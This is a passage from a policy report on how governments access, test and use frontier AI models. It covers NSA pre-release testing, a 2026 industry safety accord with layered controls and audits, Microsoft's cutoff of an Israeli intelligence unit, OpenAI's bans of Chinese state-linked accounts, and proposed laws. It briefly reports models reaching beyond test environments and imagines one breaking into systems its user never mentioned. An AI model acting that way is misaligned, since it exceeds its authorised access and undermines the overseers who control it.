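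Testing and use are also hard to separate. A natural way to measure a model's hacking ability is to give it real software and see whether it finds unknown flaws. Suppose the NSA tries a new model on a widely used email server, and the model finds a way to read other people's messages. The NSA could tell the manufacturer, which would then fix the flaw, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on a foreign ministry. Either choice would fit the NSA's mission, which includes both protecting American national security systems and collecting foreign intelligence.

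The government already has a procedure for such choices, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh the benefit of fixing a flaw against its value for intelligence. The order does not mention it. The order creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, but does not require the NSA to send the clearinghouse what it finds while testing a model.

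The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack. The NSA has a stake in both, because its director decides which models are dangerous enough to need special handling and its staff may benefit most from getting them early.

The framework could reduce this conflict by prohibiting operational use until the developer releases the model and requiring the NSA to log every prompt during testing. The agency's inspector general could then check the log without revealing the benchmarks to anyone outside the agency. The secret framework may already include such rules.

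The order's known conditions mostly protect the developer. Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order gives no comparable protection to people harmed by an agency's use of the model, and it states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government.

### Arguments for and against the secret review

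The White House argues in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) that the order strengthens cybersecurity and protects critical infrastructure while keeping the United States ahead in AI. A head start for defenders is valuable. If a new model can find flaws in hospital software in minutes, the hospital needs a fix before criminals can use the same model. The review also lets the government take its own measurements instead of relying on the developer's assurances. Classifying the benchmarks is sensible because published ones could help foreign intelligence services and let developers train their models to pass them.

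Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, objected that the order leaves companies free to release powerful models, JURIST reported. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that the order, though formally voluntary, creates a substantial system for reviewing models before release.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government may reasonably review models before release, but objects that it does not disclose how it uses its discretion. Developers cannot predict whether the NSA will designate their models, and they have no published way to appeal. The government has also published no criteria for choosing the roughly 100 organizations that have early access. During the summer, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 gradually over two weeks. De Mooy argues that this exposed unanswered questions about when the 30-day period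 starts, who can extend it and what happens when it ends.

Her best comparison is with export controls. For decades, the US government published the technical limits that triggered a review, such as encryption key length, but kept its assessment methods classified. This let companies know what the rules required without revealing to foreign governments how American officials tested the products.

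Such a limit is harder to write for AI. De Mooy acknowledges that a threshold based on the computing power used in training would miss later changes that make a model more capable. A published list of dangerous abilities could also leave out one that nobody foresaw. Officials therefore need some discretion over which models to review. But that discretion does not justify hiding how many models they reviewed, how long each review took or how it ended. De Mooy wants the government to publish yearly figures on all three, and to notify an inspector general or Congress if the reviewing officials fail to report.

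Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments of models. If so, the public lost one of its few official sources on what new models can do just as the NSA took a larger role in testing them.

### The White House Accord and its audits

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Three of them had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the companies should establish:

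1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

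The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei said it was only "a start." Gold and Talcott raised questions about enforcement before the White House released the text (2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*).

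On October 4, Trump announced that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would lead the "Super Intelligence Force," the task force responsible for AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The director oversees agencies that use these models, and the chairman runs an agency that investigates the companies that make them. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

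The task force met the six companies on December 3, and the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord. According to the Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post), each company has until December 31 to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date, a weaker promise than the others.

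These audits could improve the models that governments buy. A good auditor might discover that a model tries to break into systems its user never mentioned. But the accord places duties only on the companies, not on the government as a user. It asks companies to stop models from accessing systems in "unintended" ways, which doesn't cover an agency that deliberately uses a model to break into someone's phone.

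An auditor hired by a developer would also struggle to examine classified use. Anthropic has no prompts or risk scores from the Pentagon's networks to show an auditor. OpenAI says it has more control over its safeguards there, and an auditor with the right clearances might verify that, but only if the Pentagon agreed.

The accord also leaves out several government suppliers. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection did not sign it, though they are four of the eight companies with which the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements in May. Palantir, whose software brings Claude and other models to soldiers and immigration officers, did not sign either. The omission makes sense for an agreement about training, because these companies mostly deliver other developers' models. But contractors and companies that deliver models are often better placed than developers to see how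 an agency uses a model.

Agencies still have duties under other rules, such as OMB's safeguards for high-impact AI in civilian agencies. The government could have matched the companies' promises with its own, for example by letting an independent auditor check how the NSA uses the models it receives early.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. The investigation began in the summer, and the agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be costly and could force it to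 change how it designs its models.

The investigation has a plausible legal basis because federal law prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that advertises its products as safe while hiding serious failures could be liable. Enforcement could also make safety commitments more valuable, because the FTC can act if a promise misled consumers. But the FTC's power covers businesses, not federal agencies, so it cannot punish an agency for misusing a model.

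The FTC has also been less independent since June, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter* allowed the president to dismiss its commissioners without cause. If he wanted to use an investigation to get better contract terms from a company, commissioners who refused would have little protection. No public evidence shows that he has done this. The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, which accepted the Pentagon's lawful-use standard, so the investigation is less likely to be simply a punishment for Anthropic's refusal.

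### Evidence of leverage over suppliers

The strongest evidence that officials have used government powers as leverage comes from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Hegseth's February ultimatum and Trump's threat of "criminal consequences" are on the record, though the two courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Even if the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential term, as the D.C. Circuit said, it used a security power in a contract dispute.

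The evidence about an export control order from the summer is weaker. De Mooy writes that the government used the order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, which cut off customers without warning. If so, the government can temporarily close a supplier's business without publishing its criteria. This does not show that officials wanted a concession from Anthropic, because they may have had a real security concern about the models.

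The claim that early access is not really voluntary is mostly suspicion. TechTarget suggested that companies with government contracts may feel obliged to take part, and De Mooy thinks developers probably comply because resisting would hurt them more. Both explanations are plausible after what happened to Anthropic, but neither source cites a developer that wanted to refuse and was afraid to. Companies also have their own reasons to cooperate, since a government test may find a dangerous flaw and a good result reassures customers.

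Amodei signed the accord four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of his company, when he had good reason to avoid another public quarrel with the president. But he had advocated stronger AI safety rules for years, so he might well have signed anyway.

Proof of pressure would most likely be in private messages between officials and companies. The public can read some of those messages in Anthropic's case because the company sued and the government had to file its records. A developer that gives in to a threat has little reason to sue, so successful pressure is less likely to leave a public record than pressure that fails.

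## When a supplier cuts off a foreign state: Israel and China

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services it sold to the Israeli military, after reports that an intelligence unit had used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls. Companies have rarely enforced their terms against a state security agency so publicly. OpenAI has also banned accounts it linked to Chinese state bodies. But the Chinese army and police can download open-weight models, and no supplier can then revoke access or see how they use the models.

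### What the Israeli army bought from Microsoft

The public got its first detailed view of these purchases in January 2025, from leaked commercial records. According to +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, the army began buying OpenAI's GPT-4 in August 2023, two months before the Hamas attack of October 7. It bought the model through Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, rather than directly from OpenAI. During the first year of the war, translation made up about half of the Defense Ministry's use of Azure's AI services, and GPT-4 about a quarter.

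The army's use of these services in March 2024 was 64 times higher than in the month before the war, according to the same records. *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) puts the increase by that month at nearly 200 times. The two investigations probably used different measures or starting points. Both figures show very fast growth, though possibly from a small base.

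About a third of the purchases were for systems isolated from the internet, which suggests intelligence or combat work more than office tasks, though the purchases do not show what the army did with the models. An Israeli intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that he used Azure to search transcribed and translated calls and messages. For example, he could find people giving each other directions, then use the military's own AI systems to work out where they were. The military says an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations, but one officer had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect translations.

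OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military. It had no contract with the military, but the army got OpenAI's model through Microsoft, much as American forces got Claude through Palantir. Microsoft had the customer relationship, so it was mainly responsible for enforcing any limits.

### Two reviews and two results

After its employees protested, Microsoft (2025) announced in May that an internal review and an outside firm had found "no evidence" that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza or that Israel's defense ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents.

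On August 6, The Guardian and two Israeli outlets published a much more specific allegation. Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the NSA, was storing recordings of millions of calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. The unit's own servers could store the calls of only tens of thousands of suspects. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources at the company and in Israeli intelligence.

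The documents suggested that Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. They did not show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said the archive was "where they find the excuse" when the army lacked a good reason to arrest someone.

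Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians, which its standard terms prohibit. Nine days later it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On September 25, Microsoft president Brad Smith told employees that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's reporting and that the company had disabled some services.

### What Microsoft could and could not check

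Smith (2025) explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators examined only Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without opening the ministry's files. The business records contained information about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

Such records can show the size and type of a service, but not whose data it holds. If a military customer rents thousands of terabytes of storage and also buys a speech-to-text tool, the bills suggest a very large audio archive. They do not show whether it holds intercepted phone calls or the army's own radio traffic. The Guardian's sources could explain what the archive was. Smith acknowledged that these sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

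This barrier was partly a choice, and a defensible one, because a cloud company that opened customers' files whenever someone accused them of wrongdoing would endanger every hospital and newspaper that used it. Other barriers were technical. Microsoft cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or how Israel uses its government cloud, which other companies run. Anthropic has even less information about how Claude is used on classified American networks, because it cannot see any of the prompts there.

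The May review probably failed because nobody had told the reviewers where to look, whereas the August report named a unit, a type of data and a country. Microsoft's staff in Israel may also have kept relevant facts from headquarters. Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that some of the employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were reservists, and that the inquiry examined their conflicting loyalties. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at the subsidiary were not supposed to learn exactly what the project was, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out."

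### What stopped, what continued and where the data went

Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, but did not publish a list. It kept the ministry as a customer. In June 2026 it said it still supplied software, engineering help, Azure storage and AI services such as translation, and still helped protect Israeli networks from attack. *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), an October filing by Investor Advocates for Social Justice, cites at least 635 active subscriptions with the Israeli military.

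Unit 8200 apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, before Microsoft acted, according to extracts from The Guardian in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* put the amount at up to 8,000 terabytes. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon Web Services instead. Neither Amazon nor the military responded to questions about this.

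Amazon would have been a safer choice for the unit. In October 2025, The Guardian and its partners reported that Project Nimbus, Israel's large cloud contract with Google and Amazon, bars both companies from suspending service because of how the government uses it. If the reporting is right, Israel had already obtained something close to an any-lawful-use clause, or perhaps something stronger.

Israeli military officials told local media that Unit 8200 had backed up its data and that the army had lost no operational capability. They had an obvious reason to play down the damage, and Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) reported that the unit had lost large-scale processing and AI analysis tools and that changing providers would take time. The cutoff most likely delayed the unit's work and cost it some money but did not end the surveillance.

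The seven weeks between the article and the cutoff gave the unit plenty of time to copy everything. Moving the recordings also put them beyond the reach of Dutch courts. Israel's Justice Ministry had warned in 2022 that lawsuits abroad might force cloud companies to hand over data.

### The pressure on Microsoft

Journalists supplied the evidence, but employees and investors had made the subject hard for Microsoft to ignore. Workers interrupted the chief executive's speech in May 2025 and helped set up a protest camp at headquarters that August. Microsoft fired four of the workers who protested. It later created an anonymous channel for staff to report concerns about how customers use its technology. The channel might reveal the next case sooner, though the firings may discourage staff from using it.

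In July 2025, 60 investors with $80 million in shares asked for a review of how Microsoft monitors customers who misuse its AI. A proposal along these lines won over 26 percent of the vote at that year's annual meeting, a high figure for a proposal that management opposed. Holders of more than $300 million in shares backed a similar proposal for the meeting of December 8, 2026.

The inquiry ended in June 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirmed the September findings and announced five changes, including stricter review of national security contracts before signing and periodic checks when a customer's circumstances change. Microsoft had promised in August 2025 to publish the inquiry's factual findings, but the summary describes the evidence in about two sentences. The investors object that the summary does not address whether the army used the recordings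 to choose targets, and that the promised changes have no deadlines.

The head of Microsoft's Israeli business left around the same time, reportedly after a controversy over breaches of the company's code of ethics. Several other managers also left, according to Davies and Abraham. EFF took the chief's departure as a sign that a company can be held at least partly to its own human rights standards. Microsoft's summary does not mention the departures.

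Microsoft's critics want much more. The joint letter in Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) urges the company to suspend all business that contributes to grave abuses by Israeli government bodies. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported that protest organizers were still demanding a complete break with the military a year after the camp. On December 7, 2026, a coalition of legal groups repeated the demand for the full findings, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026).

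That same day, two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work, medical care or family visits. They say a whistleblower's logs show that Microsoft's Dutch servers handle the app's security and login functions, according to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*. The allegations are unproven so far, but if European privacy law covers the data, a regulator could demand the technical records that Microsoft's own investigators chose not to open.

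### Israel's position

The Israeli military says it works with civilian companies under legally supervised agreements and follows international law. It told Mednick and colleagues that AI tools make intelligence more accurate, that analysts examine each target independently with senior officers, and that the tools have often reduced civilian casualties. After the August article appeared, a military spokesperson denied that Microsoft was helping, or had ever helped, the army store or process data. The denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own evidence, unless the spokesperson meant only that Microsoft's staff did not handle the data.

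Intelligence officers gave the stronger defense that the recordings had saved Israeli lives. The project grew out of a wave of stabbings and car attacks in 2015, many by teenagers unknown to the security services. Yossi Sariel, who later commanded Unit 8200, argued that traditional intelligence does not work against attackers who may decide to act less than a day beforehand. If nobody knows in advance whom to watch, keeping everyone's calls for later searches makes obvious military sense. But it also treats a whole population as suspects, and it did not prevent the October 7 attack, although most of the archive's Gaza material may date from after the attack.

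Israel could also make the Pentagon's argument that a private company should not overrule an elected government on security, especially in wartime. The argument is weaker for Israel than for the United States because most Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza cannot vote for the Israeli government that authorizes surveillance of them.

Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, argues that technology companies can be an important check because courts tend to defer to the executive on security and an agency that has just failed badly has strong reasons to expand its surveillance. But he doubts that companies are well placed to judge which programs are justified. He also asks where a company should draw the line, for example whether Microsoft should withdraw even Excel if it objects to a surveillance program.

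Berger also warns that security agencies may respond by avoiding private suppliers, particularly foreign ones. Unit 8200 could probably do this. One source told +972 Magazine that moving the data to Microsoft had cost significantly more than buying servers would have. If an agency ran an open-weight model on its own servers, no outside company would have even billing records to examine.

### OpenAI's bans of accounts linked to the Chinese state

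OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, but people there reach it through software that hides their location. OpenAI's threat reports, published every few months, describe accounts it has banned for hacking, fraud, surveillance or propaganda. The October 2025 report described users apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One had asked for help with a proposal for a system to track the travel of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and others whom the police considered high-risk. China's embassy in Washington dismissed the allegations as groundless.

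The February 2026 report describes a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister, partly by stirring up anger over American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit a status report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

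OpenAI could detect this because it runs ChatGPT on its own servers and could read the conversations. Its investigators compared the user's reports with public websites and found matching activity, including hashtags that attacked Takaichi on a Japanese site for artists. The user had also described efforts to intimidate Chinese dissidents abroad, for example by impersonating American immigration officials. OpenAI then banned the account.

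The refusal did not stop the campaign, and the ban presumably did not either, because the operators could use another model or write the posts themselves. The main benefit was that OpenAI's report described the operators' methods to other platforms and the targets, so the operators would have to change them. OpenAI could report the methods only because a careless user kept entering details of the campaign into an American chatbot after the refusal. A more disciplined official would have used a model inside China, and OpenAI would have learned nothing.

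The public also has to rely heavily on OpenAI's judgment. The company publishes selected prompts and links to public posts, but outsiders cannot examine the accounts or check its claim that a user worked for the Chinese state. A wrongly banned researcher would have little chance to contest the ban.

### Chinese state use of open-weight models

A case in OpenAI's February 2025 report shows the limits of banning users. A group of accounts used ChatGPT to debug code for a tool meant to scan Western social media for calls to protest against China and send reports to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI found signs that the tool ran on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. OpenAI could cut off the group's access to ChatGPT, but neither it nor Meta could shut down the tool.

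The best-known military example is ChatBIT. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers, some from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had built it on an early version of Llama. They had trained it further on military dialogues to gather and process intelligence and answer officers' questions. Another paper Reuters found described using Llama for "intelligence policing," to process large amounts of data and help police make decisions. The papers don't establish that soldiers or police rely on these tools.

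Meta's license prohibited military use, and the company called ChatBIT unauthorized. But it had no practical way to enforce the ban, because anyone with a copy of the model can run it on an isolated computer and train away its refusals. Within days of the Reuters report, Meta announced that American defense agencies and their contractors could use Llama for national security. Meta presented this as support for the United States and its allies, but its ban on military use no longer applied equally to all governments.

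Chinese models have since made Llama less important. In October 2025, Reuters reviewed research papers, patents and procurement records and found that a dozen Chinese army tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to drive itself and support combat operations. Tenders and sales presentations are stronger evidence of demand than of working systems.

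DeepSeek releases its main models under the MIT license, which does not prohibit any uses, so military use does not breach a contract. The company would have little freedom to object, because Chinese law requires organizations to support state intelligence work. As far as outsiders can tell, any check on military use would have to come from inside the Chinese state, where the courts and the press are not independent. Foreign journalists learned about this use mostly because the army still publishes some of its tenders.

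Open-weight models also have benefits for accountability. Independent researchers can test them without the developer's permission, and a government that uses one does not depend on a foreign company that might withdraw it for political reasons. But the same freedom from the developer's control also lets a police force use such a model unseen.

| | Microsoft and the Israeli military | OpenAI and Chinese state-linked accounts | Open-weight models in China |
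|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier can see | Purchases, storage volumes and its own staff's messages | Prompts, uploaded files and answers | Nothing, if the user runs the model privately |
| What it can stop | Services on its own cloud | Accounts it has identified | Nothing that users have already downloaded |
| What the user can do next | Move to another cloud or buy servers | Open a new account or change models | Continue as before |
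| Political cost of acting | High: the customer is a close American ally | Low: Washington welcomes it, and there is no state contract to lose | None for Meta, which cannot act; very high for a Chinese company |

### Whether companies are stricter with foreign governments

American companies probably enforce their terms more readily against foreign states than against their own government, though there are too few public cases to be sure. Microsoft disabled services to an Israeli unit, but no similar action against an American security agency is publicly known. The investors' filing cites reports that ICE tripled its reliance on Microsoft's cloud in the second half of 2025, amid allegations that the technology was helping an immigration crackdown.

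In the Israeli case, leaked documents and insiders described a particular archive and how the army used it. The evidence about ICE is less specific, because its growing volume of data could consist largely of emails and case files. Microsoft might suspend an ICE service if it received equally specific evidence, but it would risk much more than it did with Israel. Besides taking its business elsewhere, the US government can investigate Microsoft, restrict its exports and exclude it from federal contracts. Any supplier would have to take that risk seriously after what happened to Anthropic, especially since several competitors have accepted the Pentagon's lawful-use terms.

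American companies have sometimes refused government customers at home. In 2020, during nationwide protests against police violence, Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling face recognition to American police. Anthropic later refused the Pentagon's terms. Nor do companies always enforce their terms strictly against foreign customers. The investors say one of Microsoft's cloud customers was Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance firm that they link to the repression of Uyghurs. Microsoft also supplied Israel's military for decades before it disabled any services.

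The financial and political risks of acting therefore explain these decisions better than nationality alone. Cutting off a Chinese user can be expensive but is politically safe in Washington. Amodei has said that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Acting against an ally is politically riskier, and Microsoft acted against Israel only after a detailed exposé and months of protest.

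Microsoft's planned reforms have a similar gap. The company will review how it manages employees' security clearances in "relevant non-U.S. markets," because an employee with a foreign clearance may be unable to tell headquarters what a customer is doing. American clearances can cause the same problem, but the June summary does not include them in that review.

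## Laws and proposals that would bind government users

Microsoft could cut off part of the Israeli military's service because it ran the service itself. A supplier cannot do this when a model runs on a government's own network, so the law has to set the limits there. Europe has the broadest AI law in force, but the American proposals that would restrict agencies most have not been enacted.

To compare these laws and proposals, suppose the head of a domestic security agency secretly tells three loyal employees to profile opposition candidates, their donors and the journalists who cover them. The employees give agency files and purchased location records to a language model on a closed network. Nobody writes down the reason. In most democracies the order would already be illegal, so another ban would add little by itself. A useful law would also make it likely that someone outside the agency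 learned of the project and could stop it, even if the agency head ignored the rules.

### The EU AI Act and its national security exclusion

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to public authorities as well as companies. Since February 2025 it has prohibited a few uses, including scoring people by their behavior or personal traits if the score leads to unjustified treatment. Using such profiles to choose whom to audit for taxes would probably break this rule, but keeping them in secret might not if nobody has acted on them yet.

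The act puts many other police, migration and welfare uses in a high-risk category, including profiling people during a criminal investigation. An authority that uses a high-risk system must have trained staff oversee it, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, assess its effect on fundamental rights, and register it in an EU database. The entries for police and migration systems are open to regulators but not to the public. Regulators can also demand documents and order an authority to fix or withdraw a system. Each country decides whether its regulators may fine public bodies.

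These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments to the act appear to have postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses described here. Authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

Even then, the agency head could easily try to avoid the act by describing the opponents as a security threat, because it excludes AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member countries, so lawmakers had limited room to cover these uses. A court could reject the agency head's description, and a system that also did ordinary police work would not be excluded, but someone would first have to discover the project.

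A Polish case suggests how hard it would be to discover government misuse of an AI model. In 2019, someone used the spyware Pegasus to repeatedly hack the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the main opposition party's election campaign. Poland's government had bought Pegasus but denied misusing it. The hacking came to light two years later because researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found traces of it on his phone. The lower house of parliament opened a full inquiry only after that government had lost power. An AI model that analyzes data an agency already holds would leave no such traces on the victim's phone.

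### Britain's voluntary agreements and transparency records

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on subjects such as using AI in public services and sharing safety research. The memoranda are not legally binding, and they mostly describe cooperation rather than limits on what officials may do with a model.

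Government departments must also publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public. This rule, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, became mandatory for central government in February 2024, but it is government policy, not a statute. A critical report from the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records by January 2025, and more have appeared since. There is no complete public count of the tools that should have a record, so a compliance rate is hard to calculate. Departments can withhold records on national security grounds, so the profiling project would not appear.

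Britain's surveillance law offers better protection. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence agency generally needs a warrant to keep and search a large dataset about people who are mostly of no interest to it. A minister issues the warrant and a senior judge normally has to approve it, though Parliament relaxed the rules in 2024 for data in which people have little expectation of privacy. Inspectors with security clearances examine the agencies' records, and they have a legal right to do so whatever software an agency uses. An agency head who never applied for a warrant might still escape notice for a while. A special tribunal hears complaints from people who suspect surveillance but cannot prove it.

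### What Congress has passed and proposed

The US Congress has mostly required agencies to report on AI instead of prohibiting particular uses. The defense authorization act for 2026 included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Earlier defense acts require the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of changing its directive on autonomous weapons, and to report through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would write the directive's requirement for human judgment into law. Because these rules cover only weapons, they would not reveal a profiling project.

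The AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026, would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for mass domestic surveillance, autonomous killing and launching nuclear weapons. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber. It would not apply to a domestic security agency outside the Pentagon, and even within the Pentagon, its limit on mass surveillance might not cover profiles of a few thousand chosen opponents.

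The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in 2024, but it never became law. The bill would add a check from outside the agency by requiring a court order for much of the data that agencies now buy. An agency head who wanted location records for an improper purpose would have to deceive a judge or do without them. Employees could still use an AI model on files the agency already held.

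Suppliers have little protection from retaliation. Federal law protects a defense contractor's employees from reprisal by their employer for reporting illegal conduct, but it does not stop the Pentagon from excluding the company. Congress does not appear to have passed a law to close that gap since the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. A company that suspected the profiling would take a large risk by asking about it.

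Another bill, the REAL Act, would bind federal officials directly, but only by requiring them to disclose AI-generated content in their publications. As of February 2026, it had not moved beyond introduction, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

### The three frontier AI bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

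| Proposal | Who would test models | Main powers | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organizations | Blocking dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised version; no formal Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organizations | Approval required before a developer releases an advanced model | New bill; no Republican backer |
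| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Safety standards, blocking releases, and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

As Hashim and colleagues describe them, all three regulate developers, and none limits what an agency may do with a model it has bought. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so it would not cover the profiling, which the agency head would intend. The act's evaluators might notice that a developer had trained a government-specific model to refuse almost nothing, but they would work for the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss.

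The proposals are also far from becoming law. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, which would require audits and transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released only an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

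### Congressional approval before deployment

A proposal from the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, is aimed directly at government users. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, argues that Congress cannot anticipate every choice in the design of a government AI system, but should not leave the executive to make those choices alone. He compares his solution to the Senate's confirmation of senior officials, since one AI system might eventually do the work of a whole department. It would work as follows:

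1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases," which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home.
2. It prohibits AI in those areas by default, with exceptions for narrow systems and for testing and development.
3. The president submits a detailed proposal for a particular system, including its safeguards, test results, authorized users and permitted purposes.
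4. Congress negotiates changes and approves the deployment through an ordinary law, perhaps with an expiry date and reporting duties.
5. Officials who willfully break the prohibition, and vendors who willfully help them, face civil and criminal penalties.

O'Keefe's rule would make the profiling much easier to prosecute. A prosecutor or plaintiff would only have to prove that officials had knowingly used a model for domestic intelligence without approval, whereas current law would probably require proof that the agency chose its targets for political reasons. The vendor would also have a good reason to ask what its product was for. But the agency head might instead misuse a system already approved for counterterrorism. Investigators would then depend on the conditions Congress had attached, especially those on record keeping.

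O'Keefe takes seriously the objection that Congress is too polarized and has too little expertise to approve complex technology. A deadlocked Congress might leave police without a tool that could find kidnapped children. He replies that the early Congresses controlled military spending down to the number of troops and their daily rations, and that Congress still takes a close interest in major weapons purchases. He would also give Congress its own AI research office, with separate staff for the majority and the minority and secure computers for examining classified systems.

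The new office would help with expertise but not much with deadlock, as O'Keefe concedes. A majority from the president's party might also approve whatever he proposed. The president would also have to sign the original prohibition into law, or Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

The penalties are weaker than they sound. O'Keefe models them on the Antideficiency Act, which makes it a crime for officials to knowingly spend more than Congress has provided. No official appears ever to have been convicted under that law. The Justice Department would be unlikely to prosecute an agency head who was acting for the president, and the president could issue a pardon. Without a pardon, a later administration would normally have five years from the offense to bring charges. The risk of later prosecution might still deter the three employees, who have less reason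 than the agency head to expect the president's protection.

### The coup argument and Forethought's proposals

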